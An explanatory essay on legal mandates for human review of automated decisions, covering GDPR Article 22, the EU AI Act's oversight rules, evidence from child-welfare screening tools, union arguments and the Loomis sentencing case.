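# The Case Against Human-in-the-Loop Mandates and Proposed Alternatives

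## What human review mandates require

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal or policy requirement that a person review, approve or make a decision that an automated system has produced or recommended. Governments write these rules for decisions with serious consequences for individuals, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a loan, or goes free before trial. They hope to keep the consistency and accuracy expected of automation while having a person guard against its mistakes. People disagree about whether human reviewers can do this, and about what should replace them if they can't. The rules vary considerably in what the person must do and when.

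The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of AI uses that EU law treats as high-risk. One is a system that takes an application for social benefits, checks it against external databases and generates a decision on eligibility. If one of those databases still lists a job the applicant lost two months ago, the system could count wages the applicant no longer earns and refuse the claim.

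A person could intervene in this process at four points. The first is before the agency adopts the system. Officials run it on old claims whose correct outcome they know, find out how often late employment records cause wrong decisions, and decline to use it until the supplier fixes the fault. Testing a system and justifying its use before it can affect anyone is called ex ante validation. The second point is after the system has refused the claim but before the refusal takes effect. A case handler opens the file, sees the dismissal letter that the applicant attached, and grants the claim. If nobody does that, the third point is after the applicant receives the refusal and objects, when an official looks at the claim afresh. The fourth is an audit. An auditor may pull several hundred refusals a year later, trace a cluster of them to the same database, and make the agency reopen them, but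 by then this applicant has gone a year without the money.

In *routine review*, a person reviews every case, or every case of a certain kind, before the decision takes effect. In *review on request*, a person reviews an automated decision only if the affected person asks. The two differ largely in who carries the burden. Routine review takes an official's time on every claim, including those the system got right. Review on request takes an official's time only when somebody complains, but it relies on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. An applicant who does not understand the letter, or does not know that a machine wrote it, may never ask.

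Testing before adoption and later audits are forms of institutional oversight, which controls whether and how an organisation uses a system. Lawyers usually reserve "human in the loop" for people involved in single decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which covers the case handler and the official who hears the objection but not the tester or the auditor. They adopt this definition because most regulators think that way, but warn that it misleads because people shape these systems in many other ways.

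### Three kinds of mandate

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) sorts 41 policy documents that prescribe or advise human oversight of government algorithms by their central principle. Twenty-three are laws or bills, and eight are official guidance. Ten concern American risk-assessment tools that Green chose because they were controversial, including some used in criminal justice and one in child welfare. Green found the documents through legislative searches, academic articles, news stories and vendors' manuals, so the counts give only a rough idea of how common each type is worldwide.

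Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, meaning those in which no person meaningfully took part. Most are modeled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and South Africa forbid such decisions by default, as the GDPR does, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected protections. Twelve of the documents include an explicit right to review on request, in which a person looks at the decision afterwards. Restrictions on solely automated decisions set conditions for leaving people out but don't require an agency to review every claim. An agency that doesn't want to meet those conditions can have a case handler look at the output instead.

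Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. One of them, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, requires routine review of federal decisions with a high or very high impact. The 2021 text that Green quotes requires specific points of human intervention and says that "the final decision must be made by a human." All ten of the American risk-tool documents are also in this group, but they require much less. For example, the developer of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that judges consult when deciding on release before trial, stresses that judges need not follow it. Such documents allow judges to *override* the system, that is, to depart from its output, but do not require them to look for reasons to do so.

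The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law lets public agencies use facial recognition for some purposes, but only if a person gives "meaningful human review" to any decision with serious consequences. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude *rubber-stamping*, which is approving a system's output without independent scrutiny. Several of these documents also raise concerns about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

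The benefit claim shows how these two easily confused faults differ. A case handler who clicks through a queue of refusals without opening the files is rubber-stamping. One who opens the file, reads the dismissal letter and still trusts the database is showing automation bias. An agency can discourage rubber-stamping by giving staff time and checking that they open files, but staff may still wrongly trust the database. Automation bias can also occur when a system gives no warning. If a fraud detector raises no alert, the handler may not look for fraud. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and they call accepting wrong advice an error of commission.

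Two rates describe how well a reviewer uses the power to override. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes. Both rates are zero for a reviewer who approves every output.

The standard for meaningful review is less settled. Green draws three elements from the documents. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information themselves rather than lean on the output. None of the seven documents gives a precise definition. The United Kingdom has since written "meaningful human involvement" into statute. According to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, one factor that anyone applying the test must consider is how far profiling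 produced the decision, but this still leaves much to judgment.

### GDPR Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour. Article 22(1) clearly covers the refused benefit claim.

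GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reprints the article's three exceptions. An institution may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. The article is worded as an individual right, but Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, treats it as a limit on institutions. Its *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* says automated processing "is permitted only" under one of the exceptions. On that reading, the agency needs a legal ground whether or not the applicant objects.

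The required safeguards depend on which exception applies. For contract and consent, paragraph 3 of Article 22, which appears in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency is more likely to rely on a statute, in which case Article 22 leaves the choice of "suitable measures" to the legislature. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, writing in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), interpret those measures as including human intervention too, based on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble. If the decision is based on health data, as it would be for a disability benefits claim, paragraph 4 also requires the agency to have either the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards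 in either case.

The agency in the example has two lawful ways to run its system. It can put a case handler in front of every decision, in which case Article 22 no longer applies, provided the handler has real influence. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that this oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Or the agency can automate fully under an exception and let applicants request human review afterwards. Article 22 therefore encourages routine review but does not require it, and it allows review on request instead where an exception applies. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, relies on review on request more openly. As Schwemer and Koivisto describe it, an online platform may remove a post automatically, and qualified staff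 become involved only at the complaint stage.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had apparently dropped that amendment. The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on the package on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

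### AI Act Article 14

Unlike the GDPR, which regulates the use of personal data, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates AI systems, and its human oversight rule applies mainly to whoever builds them. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act's high-risk category covers uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, including evaluating eligibility for public benefits.

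The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and they must have a stop button or something like it. Schwemer and Koivisto object that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers.

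Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, don't require this either. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system runs, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It remains free to organise its own staff. On that wording, a benefits agency could comply with a small team that monitors refusals, reviews the doubtful ones and can halt the system, even if most refusals are sent without anyone reading them. Those unread refusals would still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so the agency would need one of Article 22's exceptions to issue them.

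Article 14 imposes routine review in only one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, matches someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The drafters thus had wording for case-by-case approval and used it for a single technology.

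Adding a case handler also has different effects under the two articles. In the Commission's examples, a system that analyses claims for unemployment benefit is high-risk whether it decides alone or only recommends an outcome to a handler. So if the handler has real influence, Article 22 no longer applies to the agency, but the AI Act's duties still do. Only tools with a more limited role fall outside the high-risk category. In the Commission's view, a program that summarises medical reports for a handler is not high-risk, because it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

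None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefit eligibility, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. Systems already in service when the duties begin must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces its benefit system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting Article 14, although Article 22 already binds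 the agency.

### The positions in the dispute

Defenders of mandates argue that a person involved in the decision can correct the system's errors and respond to individual circumstances that a fixed rule would miss. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for example, argues for keeping human experts and using machines to support them. Critics who want tighter limits on automation reply that reviewers cannot reliably do this job, and that the promise of review gives agencies an excuse to adopt systems they should have rejected. Green, one of these critics, would require agencies to justify a system publicly before using it. Critics who want more automation argue that the reviewer's own errors and prejudices may be worse than the machine's. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, Alex Miller argued for replacing human deciders with algorithms to reduce bias.

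Crootof and colleagues take no side, partly because they "generally can't agree with each other", as they say in a footnote. They do agree that legislators often put a person in the loop without working out what that person should do.

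## The case for requiring human review

The case for a mandate is that a person can do useful work that the system can't, and that an institution trying to save money may not pay for that work unless the law requires it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, agreed only after a class action to have a person check every fraud finding. Some of this work has little to do with making decisions more accurate. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may play, sometimes several at once.

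### Nine roles

The *corrective* role is the most familiar, and it has three forms. In error correction, the reviewer fixes a fact the system got wrong, like the case handler who reads the dismissal letter and grants the benefit claim. In situational correction, the reviewer adjusts an output that suits most people but not the person in question. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume the patient can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. A doctor who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. In bias correction, the reviewer corrects for a system that treats some groups worse than others. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men, so an officer might check a match before anyone acts on it.

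In the *resilience* role, a person takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive.

A person in a *justificatory* role gives reasons for a decision. A prisoner refused parole needs those reasons to decide whether to accept or challenge the refusal, and some systems can't give any. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But a reviewer who doesn't know why the system refused parole can only invent a reason afterwards.

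The *dignitary* role rests on the idea that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object. Some also use this idea to argue for a legal right to a human decision. A judge who listens to a defendant before passing sentence shows respect, even if a program would have chosen the same sentence. On a weaker version of the argument, the chance to be heard is what matters, and humans happen to be good at providing it.

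In the *accountability* role, the human reviewer answers for the outcome. A doctor who considers a program's advice and then chooses the treatment can fairly take the blame for a bad choice. Crootof and colleagues say this holds only if the person had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to decide. Without those, the reviewer is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system.

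The other four roles are less lofty. A *stand-in* is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, as when an agency answers its critics by pointing to a reviewer on its staff. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many current reviewers are stand-ins. A person in a *friction* role slows things down. For example, a regulator could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. A *"warm body"* role preserves a job, such as that of a trucker who stays in the cab of an automated truck. A person in an *interface* role helps others use the system, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result.

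A count of right and wrong decisions would capture error correction. It would capture situational correction only if the person counting knows the circumstances, and it might score bias correction as a mistake, because the records used to check the answers can carry the same bias as the system. It would probably miss resilience, since a test on ordinary cases may not include a breakdown. It would reflect the interface role only where a badly entered fact led to a bad decision. It would miss the remaining roles (justification, dignity, accountability, standing in, friction and keeping a job) because they could all succeed without changing any outcome.

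A defender of mandates can therefore accept that reviewers don't improve accuracy and still want human review. But the defender should say that the reviewer has a different role, because different roles require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who only explains it needs insight into the system but no power over it. Crootof and colleagues also warn that professionals often present job protection as error correction. This hides the option of demanding a better algorithm to address the errors.

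### Evidence from child protection

Error correction is the easiest role to test, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a test possible. In August 2016 the county gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a statistical tool that uses administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely it is that the authorities will later remove a child from home, or that someone will call about the child again. Staff consider the score alongside the call and the records when deciding whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had been seeing incorrect scores, though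 most were close to the right ones.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score that staff saw with the score that the tool should have displayed for 11,802 reports, excluding those that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation. If staff had simply followed the tool, they would have screened in reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct score was. Instead, among reports displayed at 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the screened-in reports whose displayed score was too low, against 15% of the other screened-in reports in that range, which suggests that staff had chosen well.

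Staff did less well when the score was too high. They screened in 57% of the reports that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports labelled mandatory. So they overrode the label more often when it was wrong, but still sent an investigator in most of those cases. Some of these families may have needed a visit for reasons that the score didn't cover. These figures compare staff decisions with the corrected score, not with what was happening to the child, so none of them is a true catch rate.

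The figures also don't show that anyone noticed a fault. Staff could open the same records that the tool had misread, and may have formed their own view. This still supports review, because an independent look at the file protects people from undiscovered faults, provided the reviewer has the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff could see the raw records, had time to read them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could not vary these conditions to test this, and they ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

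The result is also old. The decisions date from 2016 and 2017, and the tool showed only a number, without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault or persuaded staff not to look at the records. Many current systems give fluent explanations with their recommendations, and the Allegheny data can't show which effect would be stronger.

The same hotline provides some evidence that staff can correct a tool's bias. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated that if the tool had decided alone, 67.9% of the Black children in these reports would have been investigated, compared with 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The gap was 7.1 points when staff used the tool and 7.8 points before it was introduced,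 so staff kept the tool from widening the disparity but barely reduced their own. The accuracy results were much less stable. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the staff (51.0% to 46.5%), but after the county supplied corrected data, the staff were right more often (50.4% to 48.4%).

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial randomly determined whether the team deciding on an investigation could see a family's scores. Children whose teams could see the scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, yet those teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. They seem to have chosen better by combining the score, which summarised the family's history, with facts it left out, such as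 the new allegation.

The trial compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't. Defenders of mandates need a comparison between staff with the tool and the tool alone. Grimon and Mills could not legally test this, so they estimated it using assumptions that favoured the tool. Children did slightly better when staff made the decision, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The results on disparities were clearer. Using the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it, and staff with the tool produced smaller gaps between groups than the tool alone would have, although some of these estimates are imprecise. The trial is good evidence for giving staff an algorithm's advice, but weaker evidence that removing the staff would have harmed children.

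### Why unions and professional bodies want review

In the United States, much of the pressure for review clauses comes from people who would do the reviewing. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an overview for the Social Science Research Council, writes that unions and labour advocates regard these clauses as a vital protection against job loss. Protecting jobs is the "warm body" role, and some unions openly support it. When California's governor signed several AI bills in September 2026, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated them as a way to fight "AI taking over our jobs and workplaces".

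Unions also argue that frontline staff notice things the data leave out. Bonnie Castillo, then executive director of the nurses' union National Nurses United, said in a statement to the US Senate that patients are unique and much of health care is not routine. She complained that hospitals were replacing registered nurses with cheaper staff who follow an algorithm's instructions. In a survey of 2,300 members in winter 2024, National Nurses United found that about half worked in facilities that use algorithms to rate how sick patients are. About two-thirds of nurses said the computer's rating did not match their own assessment, though the survey does not show which was right.

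Mental health workers similarly say that AI systems and cuts to triage staff have led to dangerous delays and missed diagnoses (Romeo, 2026, *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*). Since both changes happened together, it is hard to know how much of the harm came from the software.

Automation may also harm staff who keep their jobs. Khan argues that when an algorithm makes the judgments, workers can lose skill and authority, and eventually earn less, yet still take the blame when the system causes harm. This particularly concerns professional bodies because their members answer personally for their work. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* says that nurses remain accountable for their decisions and that AI does not replace their judgment. It seems fair that nurses should be able to make the decisions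 they must answer for. The association's latest report also identifies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, as one of the main risks, according to Pennic (2026) in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*.

Civil society and consumer groups often join these coalitions. Supporters publicly justify review clauses as a way to maintain trust, guard against machine errors and preserve a human element in services. Khan sorts the resulting bills into four types. The simplest require only some human review, which can be so cursory that it works as an escape clause for the business. "Worker-in-command" bills give staff the right to reject, modify or override an output. A third type requires the reviewer to gather independent evidence before deciding, and the fourth reserves particular tasks for people, such as a nurse's decision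 to discharge a patient.

### Fixing weak review

Supporters of mandates often admit that much existing review is hollow, but they see this as a reason to improve it. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took this position in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee said a person's mere presence is not enough, and that reviewers need enough information and independence to reach a view that the system hasn't shaped. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

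In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) also proposes protecting reviewers' contact with colleagues, developers and the people affected. Banks argues that professionals build expertise partly by consulting each other, and may stop doing so when a system appears certain. The Colorado teams, which had about five members and had to agree unanimously, are consistent with this argument, but Grimon and Mills had no individual reviewers to compare them with.

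The authority to override a system may be harder to secure than information. In the nurses' survey, 29% said they could not override the system when they disagreed with it. National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) therefore claims a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge". Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that California now requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment, but that the governor vetoed a bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding a system. He objected that the bill would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards.

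The reply succeeds as an argument about accuracy only if better-supported reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. Suppose that a benefits system gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and that a reviewer with plenty of time catches 60% of those errors, fixing 30 claims. If the same reviewer also wrongly changes just over 3% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds about 30 errors and cancels the gain. If the system got 200 claims wrong instead, the reviewer could wrongly change up to 15% of the correct decisions before the gain disappeared. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful when the system is more accurate. Reviewers given more authority may also feel freer to override the system, both when it is wrong and when it is right. These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, so a mandate could still be worthwhile if its reviewers mostly prevented wrongful refusals and their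 own mistakes were mostly overpayments.

Supporters must also show that institutions would provide these conditions in every case and keep providing them. Reading a whole file takes time, and an agency that automated because it was short of staff would have to find staff to do it. Reviewers must also stay skilled, though new ones may never have decided a case without the system. The same hours could go into testing the system or hearing appeals, so showing that good review beats no review isn't enough.

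Those who defend human review for other reasons need different evidence. For example, if review is meant to justify decisions, the agency would have to show that the reasons its reviewers give are the ones that determined the outcome.

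## The argument that human review gives false assurance

Green argues that reviewers miss errors and that the promise of review itself does harm. Officials and the public accept systems they should reject because a person will be checking the results, and when a system hurts someone, the reviewer takes the blame. Agencies could answer the first objection by training reviewers better or giving them more time, but this would not answer the second.

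### How the argument works

Green first claims that people can't reliably do the oversight that policies ask of them. This claim rests mainly on studies of reviewers, most of which found that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Oversight is also likely to fail because an agency usually adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, especially when the reasons behind it are hidden. Green takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

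The argument then holds that the promise of oversight still makes flawed systems acceptable. When critics say that a tool makes mistakes or ignores something important, its defenders reply that staff can override it. Allegheny County, for example, said its child-welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Green argues instead that if officials trust a tool so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

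That is a good answer when the agency knows about the fault. But overrides are still a sensible precaution against faults that nobody has noticed yet, like the false zeros in Allegheny County's data.

Green argues that human review moves responsibility from the agency heads and vendors who chose and built the system to the staff who operate it.

### State v. Loomis

Green's main example of false assurance is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from data on similar people. Loomis scored high on all three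 of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the tool, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept its method secret and he could not check the score's accuracy. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether the person can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the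 sentence.

Green calls this reasoning circular. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it isn't allowed to change any, judges have no reason to look at it.

Whether Green is right depends on what "determinative" means. It could mean that the score decides the sentence regardless of what else the judge knows. A rule against that isn't circular, because other factors often support several sentences and the score could help the judge choose among them. The court seems to have had something like this in mind when it listed permitted uses. One is to identify low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison and send them elsewhere, which changes the outcome. Another is to help set conditions of probation, such as drug testing or electronic monitoring.

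But "determinative" could also mean that the score changed the sentence. On that reading Green is right, because any score that makes a difference breaks the rule. The court came close to this reading in Loomis's own case. It noted that the judge had given the score "little or no weight" and had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. So the charge of circularity applies more to the court's treatment of Loomis than to the general rule.

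The judge in Loomis described the COMPAS score as support for a conclusion already reached from other facts. The score could therefore have made no difference to Loomis's sentence and still have been useful in other cases, where a score that disagreed with the judge's conclusion might have led the judge to reconsider.

The ruling is weaker on enforcement. At sentencing, the judge cited the tool as one reason for refusing probation. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said the tool had made no difference. The judge may have been sincere, but Green cites evidence that algorithms change how people decide without their noticing. An appeal court can't rerun the hearing without the score, so it has to rely on the judge's account. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the instructions at all. He said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime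 Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score would make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid incarceration.

The court's other safeguard was a set of written warnings to accompany the scores. According to one, some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads this still can't tell whether a particular score is too high, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from the developer.

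EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron's warning that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in an experiment, reported in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. According to Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, 878 Americans with jury experience judged fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and a reward for accuracy, participants followed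 the tool less, but mostly where its advice was closer to the truth. The participants were lay people deciding on bail, and judges passing sentence may behave differently. Still, the court required the warnings so that judges could give the scores their proper weight, and the experiment found no sign that they have this effect.

The ruling has nevertheless been useful to the tool's vendor, equivant. In the headline of *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant announces that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", although the text below quotes the condition that judges use the tool properly. The court approved a tool it did not fully understand because judges would keep their discretion, and the vendor could then advertise the approval, which is the kind of legitimacy Green has in mind.

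### Who takes the blame

Green argues that human review lets an institution praise an algorithm for outperforming people, yet point to the people who check it when critics object. For example, an algorithm helps Austria's public employment service decide what support job seekers receive. The service promoted it as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

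A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame for a system's mistake can fall on the people using it. Police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. Green describes it as the first known arrest in the United States caused by faulty facial recognition. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the way police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

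The researcher M.C. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The detective did have some control, and could have investigated properly. But according to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, identifying the right person would depend almost entirely on the investigation that followed. Detroit's police leaders chose to use this system in a city with a large Black population, although the technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces. Disciplining two officers does not address that choice. The case is weaker evidence against mandates, however, because a chief can blame a detective without a legal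 requirement for human review, and Green doesn't show that such a requirement produced this chief's defence.

Blame could shift this way even if reviewers were good at their job. Suppose the benefits agency's case handlers catch nine in ten wrongful refusals. Each one they miss has a handler's name on it, while the file does not name the manager who bought a system that relies on an outdated employment database. Handlers who had enough time, information and authority might fairly answer for the errors they missed. But they did not choose the system, and asking what they missed draws attention away from the manager who did.

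Some objections to a system also have nothing to do with its errors. An officer who checks a facial recognition match can judge whether it is the right person, but not whether police should be scanning the crowd. Green argues that excellent reviewers would make such systems harder to oppose, because defenders could truthfully say that the systems rarely make mistakes. Whether this is a harm depends on the objection. Someone who opposes facial recognition only because it leads to wrongful arrests should be glad if reviewers prevent them, but preventing them does nothing for someone who opposes the surveillance itself.

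The proposals to strengthen weak review don't fully answer Green. They could make the assurance less false, but they would not hold agency heads accountable for adopting the system. A mandate doesn't have to excuse agency heads, though. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but also places duties on the provider and the deployer. Green has identified a temptation that legislators can guard against.

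### The "solely" loophole

The GDPR's Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green argues that rules of this kind don't affect many of the most controversial public systems, such as those in criminal justice and child welfare, because a person already makes the final decision. In Green's view, the rules also give other institutions a reason to add a person who does very little. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, objects that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up review departments, without seriously considering whether to use the technology.

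When a lender refuses loans automatically under the exception for contracts, a refused applicant can demand human intervention and contest the decision. If the lender instead pays a clerk to approve the refusals without reviewing them, it can say that the clerk made the decision and that these rights don't apply. An applicant who accepts this claim is worse off than if the lender had admitted to full automation.

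The lender would be wrong about the law. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) cites the Article 29 Working Party's guidance that an institution can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", such as by having a person routinely apply the machine's decisions without any actual influence on the result. The loophole therefore remains mostly because sham review is hard to prove. The applicant can't see how long the clerk spent on the file or whether the clerk was free to decide differently.

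Regulators also can't easily tell whether a reviewer is checking cases or just approving them. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who agrees with the system too often as a sign that the decision is really automated, but a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it most of the time. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns against confusing careful agreement with automatic approval, and suggests recording how long reviews take and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers find. Planted errors would be particularly useful to regulators because they test whether reviewers are actually checking.

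### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish between whether a person seems to be involved and whether that person has any influence, which gives four combinations.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk announces a decision but can't change it |
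| **No person appears to be involved** | *Faux automation*: hidden workers moderate posts that users think software is judging | *Full automation*: a machine openly decides alone |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of a thing but no longer serves its original function, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. In *skeuomorphic humanity*, a person appears to have a role in a decision but has no power over it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a motor-vehicle office that refuses to register a car because the owner has brought a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. Seeing a human clerk, the owner naturally thinks a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

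This does harm even when the decision is correct. The owner spends effort persuading someone who can't be persuaded, and may not look for another way to challenge the rule. The public also loses the chance to discuss whether a machine should be making such decisions, because people appear to be making them. Hidden human work can mislead people in the opposite direction. If users think software removed their posts, they may blame automation for a moderator's mistake and demand the wrong remedy.

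Involving a person who can't change an automated decision isn't always bad. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow that a patient may want to hear a grave prognosis from a person, even if a machine made it. This is harmless as long as the patient doesn't think the person can change the prognosis.

The Loomis case doesn't fit this account of false appearances, because the judge had real power over the sentence and everyone knew it. If the assurance there was false, it was because even a person with full authority may be unable to correct for a misleading score. A law could rule out clerks like the one in the motor-vehicle office by requiring every reviewer to have real authority, without solving that problem.

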